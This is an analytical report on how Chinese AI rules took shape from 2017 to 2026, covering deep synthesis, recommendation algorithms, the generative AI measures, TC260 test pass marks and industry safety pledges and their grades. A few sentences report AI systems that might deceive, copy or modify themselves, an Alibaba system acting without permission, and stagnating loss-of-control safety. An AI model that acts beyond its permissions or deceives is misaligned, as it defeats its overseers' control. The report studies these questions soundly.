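The burden on Tencent may be lighter than the table suggests, because a large platform already has content reviewers and its users' phone numbers, which a small competitor may lack. The rules also did not keep Tencent out of the deepfake business. In April 2023, three months after they took effect, its cloud division was selling digital doubles for 1,000 yuan (about $145). BeInCrypto's *Chinese Tech Giant Tencent to Offer Users Deepfakes* (2023) reports that customers needed to supply only three minutes of video and 100 spoken sentences.

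### How much of this was Tencent's doing

The dates support the claim that Tencent influenced the name. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before the May 2020 report. The Central Committee still used the term "deepfakes" seven months later, so the CAC must have changed the term in the following thirteen months, when Tencent's version was already in circulation.

The wording also suggests a link to Tencent's report, because it would be quite a coincidence if officials had arrived at the exact phrase "deep synthesis" independently. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, issued a month before the deep synthesis draft, already list "generative or synthetic" algorithms among the types they cover, so officials were used to writing about "synthesis" and might have added "deep" themselves. But those rules also came out after Tencent's report.

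It is much less clear how the term got into the draft. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or that it spread among policy writers until the regulators picked it up. Tencent could also have proposed it through the AIIA, whose committee was collecting companies' recommendations on deepfakes while Tencent was a council vice-chair, but no public record shows that it did.

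The case that the report shaped the duties is weak. The rule of November 2019, issued six months before the report, already required labels and banned fake news. Identity checks and content review are long-standing tools of Chinese internet control. An article published with the draft described it as a response to the Central Committee's call for action on deepfakes, so the officials had changed the name but still meant to solve the same problem.

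Tencent may have harmed itself by helping to broaden the rules. Until 2020 regulators were mostly thinking about face swapping. Tencent's report described many other uses to show how valuable the technology was, and the rules then covered those as well. Sheehan concludes that the report may have contributed to a broader but somewhat less severe regulation, but accepts that the CAC may have been planning a broad one anyway. The scope soon mattered to the whole industry, because the rules already applied to chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing.

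### ByteDance, delivery riders and the recommendation rules

ByteDance had also tried to frame an issue, with much worse results. Its news app, Toutiao, chose stories for each reader by algorithm and had become the most popular in China. In a December 2016 interview, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, described Toutiao as a neutral platform that should not push "values" on anyone and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within the month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

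The pressure grew over the next sixteen months. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, over vulgar content, "information cocoons" and copyright. In December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default channel for social news with one named after Xi's slogan "new era". ByteDance then held a public event where an engineer explained how the algorithm worked. The CAC still made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks in April 2018, and Zhang apologised.

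Some of the complaints were fair, since Toutiao did carry misleading medical advertisements. But Sheehan argues that the party cared most about who decides what people read. The party could always hold an editor responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm.

A CAC rule of December 2019 on online content told platforms to promote "positive" material and manually adjust their lists of hot topics. Full rules on recommendation algorithms followed, in draft in August 2021 and in final form on 31 December. The text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and display suitable content on front pages and in lists of popular searches. Users gain the right to turn off recommendations and delete the tags platforms attach to them. Companies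 may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

The article on workers has a different origin, *Renwu*'s September 2020 investigation into food-delivery riders. At first, the delivery platform Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes and the platform Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time, but many commentators dismissed both changes as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" rather than the "strictest" one. A month later, the CAC included protections for such workers in its draft.

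The platforms responded to the rule. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan stated in its official filing that it calculates four delivery times and picks the longest. It is less certain whether riders are better off. The state accepted the journalists' complaint but not the workers' right to organise around it, and police continued to detain the leaders of riders' strikes.

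Other ministries changed the text between the draft and the final version. The market regulator joined as a signatory, and the final version added an article against monopolistic uses of algorithms, which Sheehan thinks was most likely the regulator's work. DigiChina also noticed that the final version dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Dropping the ban relieved companies of a duty, but there is no evidence of who asked for the change.

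The fines are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and they do not cover the articles on mainstream values or workers, which regulators have to enforce through other laws. Another block on downloads would hurt a company like ByteDance far more. Lawyers at the Chinese law firm Han Kun still listed the recommendation and deep synthesis rules first in their April 2026 survey of Chinese AI regulation.

### The algorithm registry

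The recommendation rules also created the algorithm registry, and the deep synthesis rules extended it to technical suppliers. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's name, type and use, along with a self-assessment, within ten working days of starting the service.

Liu Deliang made the earliest known proposal for a registry in 2016, during a scandal over a student who died after a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tampered with search results for money. New York City's directory informs citizens about their own government, whereas the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives more information to the state than to the public. The CAC had also run a registry for blockchain services since 2019, so it may simply have reused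 a familiar tool.

The first public entries, in August 2022, contained short, non-technical descriptions. Sheehan found from the CAC's manual for companies that the agency privately collects much more, including a list of the datasets behind each algorithm and whether they contain biometric information. It withholds these details to protect trade secrets.

This division resembles "differential transparency", an idea in Tencent's earlier ARCC principles, under which different audiences receive different amounts of information and intellectual property is a reason to withhold some. Nobody has traced the division to Tencent, and a regulator that wanted both information and the companies' cooperation would probably arrive at it independently. The registry became far more demanding in 2023, when officials began using it to decide which chatbots could launch.

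### When a company can frame an issue

The same CAC bureau appears to have drafted both rules, and the same AIIA committee had studied both subjects in workshops that leading platform companies attended. Access to officials therefore cannot explain why Tencent's language succeeded and ByteDance's failed.

Timing was part of the reason. Tencent published while officials were still trying to understand deepfakes, and before most of the commercial uses had appeared. Recommendation algorithms, by contrast, already chose the news for a huge number of readers, and the party had its own account of what was wrong with them, based on its long-held view that the media should guide public opinion. Sheehan notes that deepfakes never received the same ideological scrutiny.

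The companies also asked for different things. Zhang denied that the party's standards for news applied to Toutiao. Tencent accepted that some regulation might be necessary and appealed to innovation and productivity, which the state already wanted. Tencent was also not responding to a scandal, whereas Meituan and Ele.me had to answer for injured riders under national scrutiny. Once journalists had described the harm and named the companies, a friendlier word for the algorithm would have done little to help either company.

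These are only two cases, and Tencent had only modest success even in the better one. The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures of March 2025, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cite the deep synthesis rules as part of their legal basis but use a plainer term in their title. The word Tencent wanted to replace, "deepfake", is also still in use. In September 2026 an institute of the state news agency Xinhua published an article on the growing dangers of AI-generated video and audio, which appears in English as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

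## 2023 and 2024: How the generative AI rules were drafted and loosened

Although the deep synthesis rules covered chatbots, the CAC drafted a separate, much stricter rule within five months of ChatGPT's release. The draft of 11 April 2023 made companies responsible for the truth of whatever their models produced. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August and required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and in-house use, and dropped the fines set out in the draft.

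Regulators had probably been preparing the draft for a long time. The trade lawyer Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules), cites as evidence its detailed articles on training data and on the people who label that data. Meanwhile, officials had acted informally in February, telling Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Chinese companies were hurrying to offer their own chatbots, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March.

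### The draft and the final text

The wording of the draft below comes from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023). The wording of the final text comes from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
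|---|---|---|
| Output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the service (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase the same qualities (Art. 7) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
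| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for merely unethical conduct (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or end, for illegal conduct only (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | Every public service (Art. 6) | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Penalties | Existing laws; where they are silent, warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Existing laws; where they are silent, warnings and suspension (Art. 21) |
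| Research and internal use | Not mentioned separately | Exempt if the public gets no service (Art. 2) |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Language models generate likely text, and sometimes produce confident-sounding falsehoods, called hallucinations. Read literally, the draft would have outlawed any chatbot that ever hallucinated. Kawashima thinks the final wording allows some hallucination. The requirement that training data be true and objective was just as hard to meet, because developers collect much of it from the open internet, where nobody can check every page.

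The final rules dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, which spared companies a potentially enormous cost. But Article 14 became stricter in one respect, because it added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Removing the fines made little difference, since they were small, the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes still applied, and officials could still suspend a service.

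The exemption for research may also be a smaller concession than it looks. The English translation of the draft applies it to "the research, development, and use of products" and, separately, to public services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, consider this misleading because they read the Chinese sentence as a single condition, under which the draft covered research only if it led to a public service. If they are right, the CAC clarified the scope more than it narrowed it. Under the final article, the Measures do not apply to organisations that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering it to the mainland public. This clarification still helped companies. An engineering team could test an unfinished model, and a bank could give its staff a chatbot, without wondering whether the rule covered them.

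The final text also eased several smaller duties. The draft required providers to prevent all users from relying too heavily on chatbots, but the final text mentions only minors. It also removed the separate duty to supply details of data and algorithms. Companies had to explain these only during inspections, and the officials involved had to keep trade secrets confidential. The final text also dropped a ban on building profiles of users from what they typed, which favored companies over users.

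The CAC kept its main controls on content. Services still had to uphold "core socialist values", and providers remained responsible for output as if they had produced it themselves. The final version also required that any foundation models developers used (large general models on which others build) come from lawful sources. A new Article 20 allowed the authorities to block foreign services that broke Chinese rules.

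### What companies and scholars asked for

The CAC accepted comments until 10 May. Some of the clearest criticism on record comes from a conference at Renmin University in Beijing about two weeks after the draft appeared. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued that the demand for accurate content conflicted with how generative AI works. Wu wanted regulators to focus on illegal uses at this early stage instead. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, made almost the same objection to a blanket demand for truthful data and output, as Kawashima reports from the conference summary.

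The final text met this objection in both places. It is hard to credit the change to Baidu alone, because the industry ministry's institute had publicly argued for it at the same event. Tencent had created the same difficulty in 2017 by writing with CAICT, although Baidu and the institute spoke separately.

Article 6 of the draft required every public generative AI service to pass a security assessment designed for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the requirement to services of that kind, and Article 17 of the Measures does this. In practice the limit is loose, because a chatbot open to millions of people can easily count as able to influence opinion.

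Sun and Zeng also report that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of data taken from the internet or generated by other models. Sun and Zeng themselves add that smaller companies building services on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, often have no access to the original training data. These companies could hardly vouch for that data or describe it to a regulator.

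The law firm Han Kun (2023) also published suggested changes during the comment period. After the final version appeared, the firm's lawyers wrote that the exemption for research and internal use had come from public comments and greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models.

Most of the companies' lobbying happened in private. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that large technology companies quietly asked for changes similar to those the scholars wanted. It singles out Baidu, which had a chatbot waiting for a full launch, and calls the reaction from China's AI policy community unprecedented. The documented critics were a company executive, an engineer at a state institute, scholars and lawyers. The company think tanks that were prominent in the deepfake debate are much harder to find in this one.

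### Why the CAC loosened the draft

The Politburo, the party's top policymaking body after its Standing Committee, met on 28 April, a few days after the Renmin University conference. In one sentence, it called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, an environment that encourages innovation, and attention to preventing risks. Kawashima notes that the sentence puts development and innovation before risk, and thinks the leadership probably had the CAC's draft in mind. The official questions and answers quote the sentence as part of the first reason for issuing the Measures.

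The CAC approved the Measures on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, according to the official Chinese text. They were published seven weeks later, by which time six other bodies had agreed to the text: the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC), the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security.

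Kawashima, like Singer and Sheehan, sees the new signatories as evidence that officials who favoured growth had gained ground on the CAC. The signatures alone don't prove this, because other ministries had also signed the final deep synthesis rules with the CAC. The order of the signatures is better evidence. The NDRC signed second, straight after the CAC, and Singer and Sheehan explain that this order reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, includes a new chapter on developing the technology, and confirms that each ministry regulates AI in its own field.

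The leadership had good reasons to want growth. Singer and Sheehan put growth in 2022 at 3.1 per cent, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese developers were behind in a field where many officials had thought the country was catching up or even leading. Two years of investigations and fines had frightened technology investors, and a rule that no chatbot could obey would have done so again.

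The Politburo's sentence is too general to explain why the CAC deleted a three-month deadline or narrowed the security assessment. The critics' arguments can explain such details, since they came before the final text and several match it closely, but they do not explain why the CAC was willing to listen. Most likely, the leadership's concern about growth made the CAC ready to compromise, and companies, scholars and CAICT proposed many of the compromises. The ministries probably also pushed for compromise, though their discussions remain private. The CAC gave up very little where industry's wishes conflicted with control of political content.

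### How a chatbot gets approved

For a public chatbot, the security assessment and CAC filing work much like a licence, although the Measures do not call them that. The company first tests the model and its training data, then gives the results to the authorities, who may question the model themselves. Kawashima cites a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that officials checked whether models refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or Xi's resemblance to Winnie the Pooh.

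The company's own tests follow TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued on 29 February 2024. It covers 31 kinds of risk. Twenty-nine concern harmful or unlawful content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The other two concern inaccurate and unreliable answers in services with special needs, such as medical information.

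Checks on the data begin before training. If more than 5 per cent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. Keyword filters then go through all the data. The main samples and pass marks are these:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
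| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

If a company's reviewers find 60 bad items among 4,000 pieces of training data, the data passes, because the limit is 160. The company's chatbot might then give acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 test questions, when it needs 900, and refuse 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, when it needs 285. But it would still fail for being too cautious if it also refused 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, because the limit is 15.

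The last test keeps a developer worried about censorship from making a model refuse every question about China's politics or history. The questions the model should answer include these subjects, so it has to discuss them in an acceptable way.

Chance also affects who passes the 1,000-question test. A chatbot that answers acceptably exactly 90 per cent of the time would pass only about half the time. At 92 per cent it would pass about 99 times in 100, so developers have a reason to aim somewhat above the official mark.

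The draft demanded that content be true, but the law asks companies to improve its accuracy. These numbers show that the tests for an ordinary chatbot mostly measure whether its answers are permissible, so a model could invent a scientist's date of birth and still give an acceptable answer.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced the technical document in 2025 and kept the 31 risks. It is formally only recommended, but a developer that ignores it will have trouble with its filing.

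Approvals became more frequent. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, or 302 in all. Companies had learned what officials wanted, and officials had become more confident that models would give suitable political answers. Singer and Sheehan suggest that approvals may also have increased because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user at a time, which threatens the party's control of information less than a post that spreads to millions.

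### Angela Zhang's argument about growth and safety

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that foreign readers have paid too much attention to what the Measures forbid. A government can also use a law to show what it intends and help people coordinate their plans. Chinese courts and agencies follow political signals closely, so in Zhang's view investors, judges and regulators could see from the softened text that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

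The draft strengthens this argument. If the CAC had published the final version first, companies might have noticed mainly the new duties. Because they had already seen a much harsher draft, they could tell from each deletion which way policy was moving. Zhang describes the change on accuracy as a move towards a negligence standard. A provider would no longer be at fault every time its model produced something false, but only when it had failed to take proper care.

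Early enforcement fits this account. The CAC approved services from 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. By January 2024, more than 40 models and applications had approval. Lawyers told Zhang that, since late 2023, many companies had needed only to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Zhang also cites a November 2023 ruling in which a Beijing court granted copyright in an AI-generated image. The presiding judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

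Zhang thinks the approach gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over competitors that face the EU's rules or American lawsuits. It also leaves a gap in safety, because the Measures don't cover research, internal use or services sold only to businesses, where accidents can also happen. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that China had 238 large language models by January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. Even for approved services, the assessment concentrates on content. Zhang fears that officials will act forcefully only once a danger is obvious, when it may be too late, and compares this with China's handling of Covid-19 and the property market.

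Other scholars give more weight to the controls that survived. Singer and Sheehan agree that the rules became friendlier to development, but call the technical requirements highly burdensome. Kawashima describes the Measures as a balance between competing interests that left the CAC plenty of room to control public opinion. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang treat the safety of information content as a central aim of the Measures. These views are compatible with much of Angela Zhang's argument, since a state can be strict about politics while regulating other harms lightly.

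Two of Zhang's claims need qualifying. First, the exempt research was still subject to some supervision. In September 2023 ten government bodies issued trial rules on ethics reviews in science and technology, which also apply to companies. Kawashima points out that they require a second review by outside experts for algorithms able to mobilise the public and for highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. It is unclear how thoroughly these reviews are carried out. Second, Zhang wrote that no Chinese AI law had yet been used to hold an AI company liable for infringement. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court relied partly on the Measures when it ordered a company to pay damages over AI-generated images of the superhero Ultraman.

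Robin Li's figures also prove less than they seem to, because a model without approval may be a laboratory project or an internal company tool, and many of these are harmless. The gap matters more for very capable models, which could cause damage without ever becoming a public chatbot. TC260-003 tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers, which supports Zhang's criticism on this point.

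### What CAICT and Tencent Research Institute recommended

CAICT, the MIIT institute, helped companies with the practical side of assessment while the rules were taking shape. According to Sun and Zeng, it wrote China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products, with help from more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase. Companies thus had a say in CAICT's tests while they were objecting to the CAC's draft.

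In November 2023 CAICT published a report on governing large models, subtitled "From Rules to Practice". It first covers weaknesses in the models, such as hallucination and abilities that are hard to control, and then harm to individuals, businesses and society. Its main criticism of traditional regulation is that a single approval before launch is not enough, because models change quickly. Their inner workings are also so opaque that it is hard to decide who is responsible for a failure. CAICT recommended "agile governance", in which officials adjust their methods as the technology develops and treat different risks differently.

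This is a reasonable objection to relying on a single test before launch, and also an argument for more supervision afterwards. The Measures partly addressed this by promising management "by category" and by grade of risk, but they did not define the grades.

Tencent Research Institute and other Tencent teams followed in January 2024 with a report on the safety and ethics of large models. It discusses false information, discrimination, deliberate misuse and the possibility that unexpected abilities could lead to loss of control. One chapter covers value alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match human values and intentions.

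The report explains several ways to do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers use it to train the first one. In what the American company Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Developers can also select training data more carefully, attack their own models to find weaknesses, filter the output and study how the models work internally.

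In China, "value alignment" can refer to both safety and political censorship. The training that teaches a model not to explain how to make a weapon can also teach it not to discuss Tiananmen, so a company can use much of the same engineering to reduce dangers that worry researchers everywhere and to pass the CAC's tests. Better test results alone don't show whether a model has become safer or more censored.

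Tencent's institute stayed close to its 2017 position on regulation, favouring a tolerant and prudent approach in which government, companies and researchers share the work. It had become much more practical about risk, replacing the magic spells of the earlier book with methods that engineers could apply. But developers carry out nearly all of these methods in their own laboratories, where outsiders have little chance to check the results.

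Alibaba Group took a similar line in a joint draft report on global AI governance with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The two wrote that China's government, industry and scholars had reached a basic consensus on governing generative AI after more than a year of exploration. By then companies had good reason to speak well of the framework, because the CAC had removed the demands they could not meet and large companies could afford to comply with the rest.

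## 2024 to 2026: The companies' safety commitments and what they have done since

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the "AI Safety Commitments" launched by the AIIA, the alliance that CAICT leads in practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists signatories including the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now better known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and the older AI company iFlytek. Tencent also signed, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

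The companies agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout the development of their systems. They also made six more specific pledges:

1. Give resources to teams dedicated to safety.
2. Test models rigorously, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
3. Protect data better.
4. Make the software and hardware that AI runs on more secure.
5. Be more open about their systems and allow outside oversight.
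6. Advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and for "embodied" AI, such as robots.

Nobody can enforce these pledges, but CAICT followed up on them. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile examples of good practice. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and mentioned the American documents OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

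Concordia AI considers the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. That seems right, given how many leading developers signed.

### Risk thresholds and the promise to stop

Seven months earlier, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu is the only Chinese company on the original list, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. More organisations joined later, and Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025.

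The two texts share much, including promises on testing, transparency and research. They differ most on what a company should do when it cannot make a model safe enough. The table draws on Concordia AI's summary of the Chinese text and, for the Seoul text, on Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
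|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | 17 | One at first, three by early 2025 |
| Risk assessment | Throughout development, with red teaming | At every stage of a system's life |
| Transparency | More openness, with outside oversight | A published safety framework |
| Risk thresholds | Not among the six pledges | Companies define when a severe risk is "intolerable" |
| Halting | Not among the six pledges | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold |

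A threshold is a level of risk that a company fixes before it knows how its next model will perform. The Chinese pledges require companies to look for dangers and reduce them, but not to decide how much danger is too much. If testers found that a new model gave beginners real help with a biological weapon, a company could add a weak filter, release the model and still say it had kept its pledge. A company that had signed at Seoul would have to compare the remaining danger with its own limit and stop if the danger exceeded it.

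CAICT evidently knew of this approach, since thresholds are central to both of the American documents it mentioned. It is unclear who decided to leave thresholds out of the pledges.

The Seoul promise has also proved weaker than it looks. Companies choose their own limits, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that compliance was patchy around the world and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. The two texts therefore now differ more on halting than the companies' behaviour does. The larger difference in practice is that these four companies have published safety frameworks that outsiders can criticise, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have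 not.

### Who formed CnAISDA, and what it does

Seven weeks after the companies signed, a group of Chinese institutes launched CnAISDA at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace its origins. The account begins with a few Chinese scientists who started to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The subject gained respectability in 2023, when prominent Chinese experts supported an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and China took part in the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, Chinese experts with good international connections worked to create a counterpart suited to Chinese politics.

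Three of these experts are especially prominent in CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gives it scientific authority. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council. CnAISDA's website also features Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles in 2019.

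The founding members are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three state-backed laboratories, namely Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT.

None of them is a technology company. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find CCID on the list, because it had done little on AI policy. They suggest it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

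CnAISDA's Chinese name includes the word "network", which describes it better than "association". Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Setting up a network also meant that the government did not have to choose one institute over the others. CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad, although some of its members run their own model tests. After a party meeting in July 2024 called for an AI safety supervision system, many observers had expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models, as the British and American ones do.

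CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Five months later, CnAISDA reissued the companies' commitments, which contained no thresholds.

### The July 2025 version

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CnAISDA held its first major public event since its launch. An official from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, told the audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), no official had publicly confirmed this before.

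At the same session CnAISDA released the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", a revised version of the December text. The first five pledges are unchanged. The sixth, previously about frontier research, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. The pledge no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. A new seventh pledge commits companies to join international discussions of AI safety and share good practice.

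The revised sixth pledge is broader than the old one but harder to check, because the text does not define the frontier risks. The organisers could have been more specific, since Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned the same audience that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Lab, a CnAISDA member, also published a risk framework with explicit red lines at the conference, but the companies' commitments still had no thresholds and no promise to halt.

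Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI reports that a new website run by CAICT and the AIIA listed five companies that had joined the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. AI Frontiers writes that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were missing from the second round. Both could be right if the website listed everyone who had signed either version. DeepSeek's absence would matter because the company became prominent after releasing its R1 model in January 2025, but it does not show that DeepSeek rejected the new wording or withdrew its earlier promise.

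The website also summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the pledges. CAICT had been collecting these practices since March. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on what any one company does. CAICT may have received more than it published, but outsiders could not use the summaries to check whether a particular signatory had kept its pledges.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

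The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, grades leading AI developers on safety about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies, three of them Chinese, until 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from public documents, test results, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the area grades.

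Anthropic, which came first overall, appears in the table for comparison. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
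| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Companies outside China also got poor grades. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place, and no company scored above C+.

The Chinese companies got low grades mainly for lack of published evidence. None of the three had published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found little or nothing to judge under risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. They gave some credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute also criticised all three for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to the government.

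Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, the subject of the first pledge of 2024. The institute judged Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the questionnaire. Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in unintended ways. Reviewers thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its systems acted without permission. They criticized its treatment of employees who speak out, citing retaliation against a person who had reported a sexual assault.

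Z.ai and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted then that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk, so its F in that area six months later is surprising. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators between editions. Such changes could explain a fall from D to D-, and the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

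The institute acknowledges that the index cannot distinguish a company that does little testing from one that tests but does not publish the results. The grades are good evidence that Chinese developers publish little, but weaker evidence of what they do internally. Independent tests of the models help because they do not depend on what a company discloses.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

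Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025, and its first report covered the third quarter of that year. The platform tracks models from 15 developers in China and abroad, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

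Concordia AI assesses many developers' models in the same four areas and reports on them repeatedly, to address two weaknesses in the existing evidence. Developers assess their own models in different ways, and nobody independent checks the results. Outside researchers usually test models only once, so their findings cannot show whether risks are rising or falling.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had been improving in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

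The index can rise without developers becoming more careless, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail, even if they fail no more often than before. The new version may also measure some things differently. The platform covers foreign developers too, so the overall rise cannot be attributed to Chinese companies alone.

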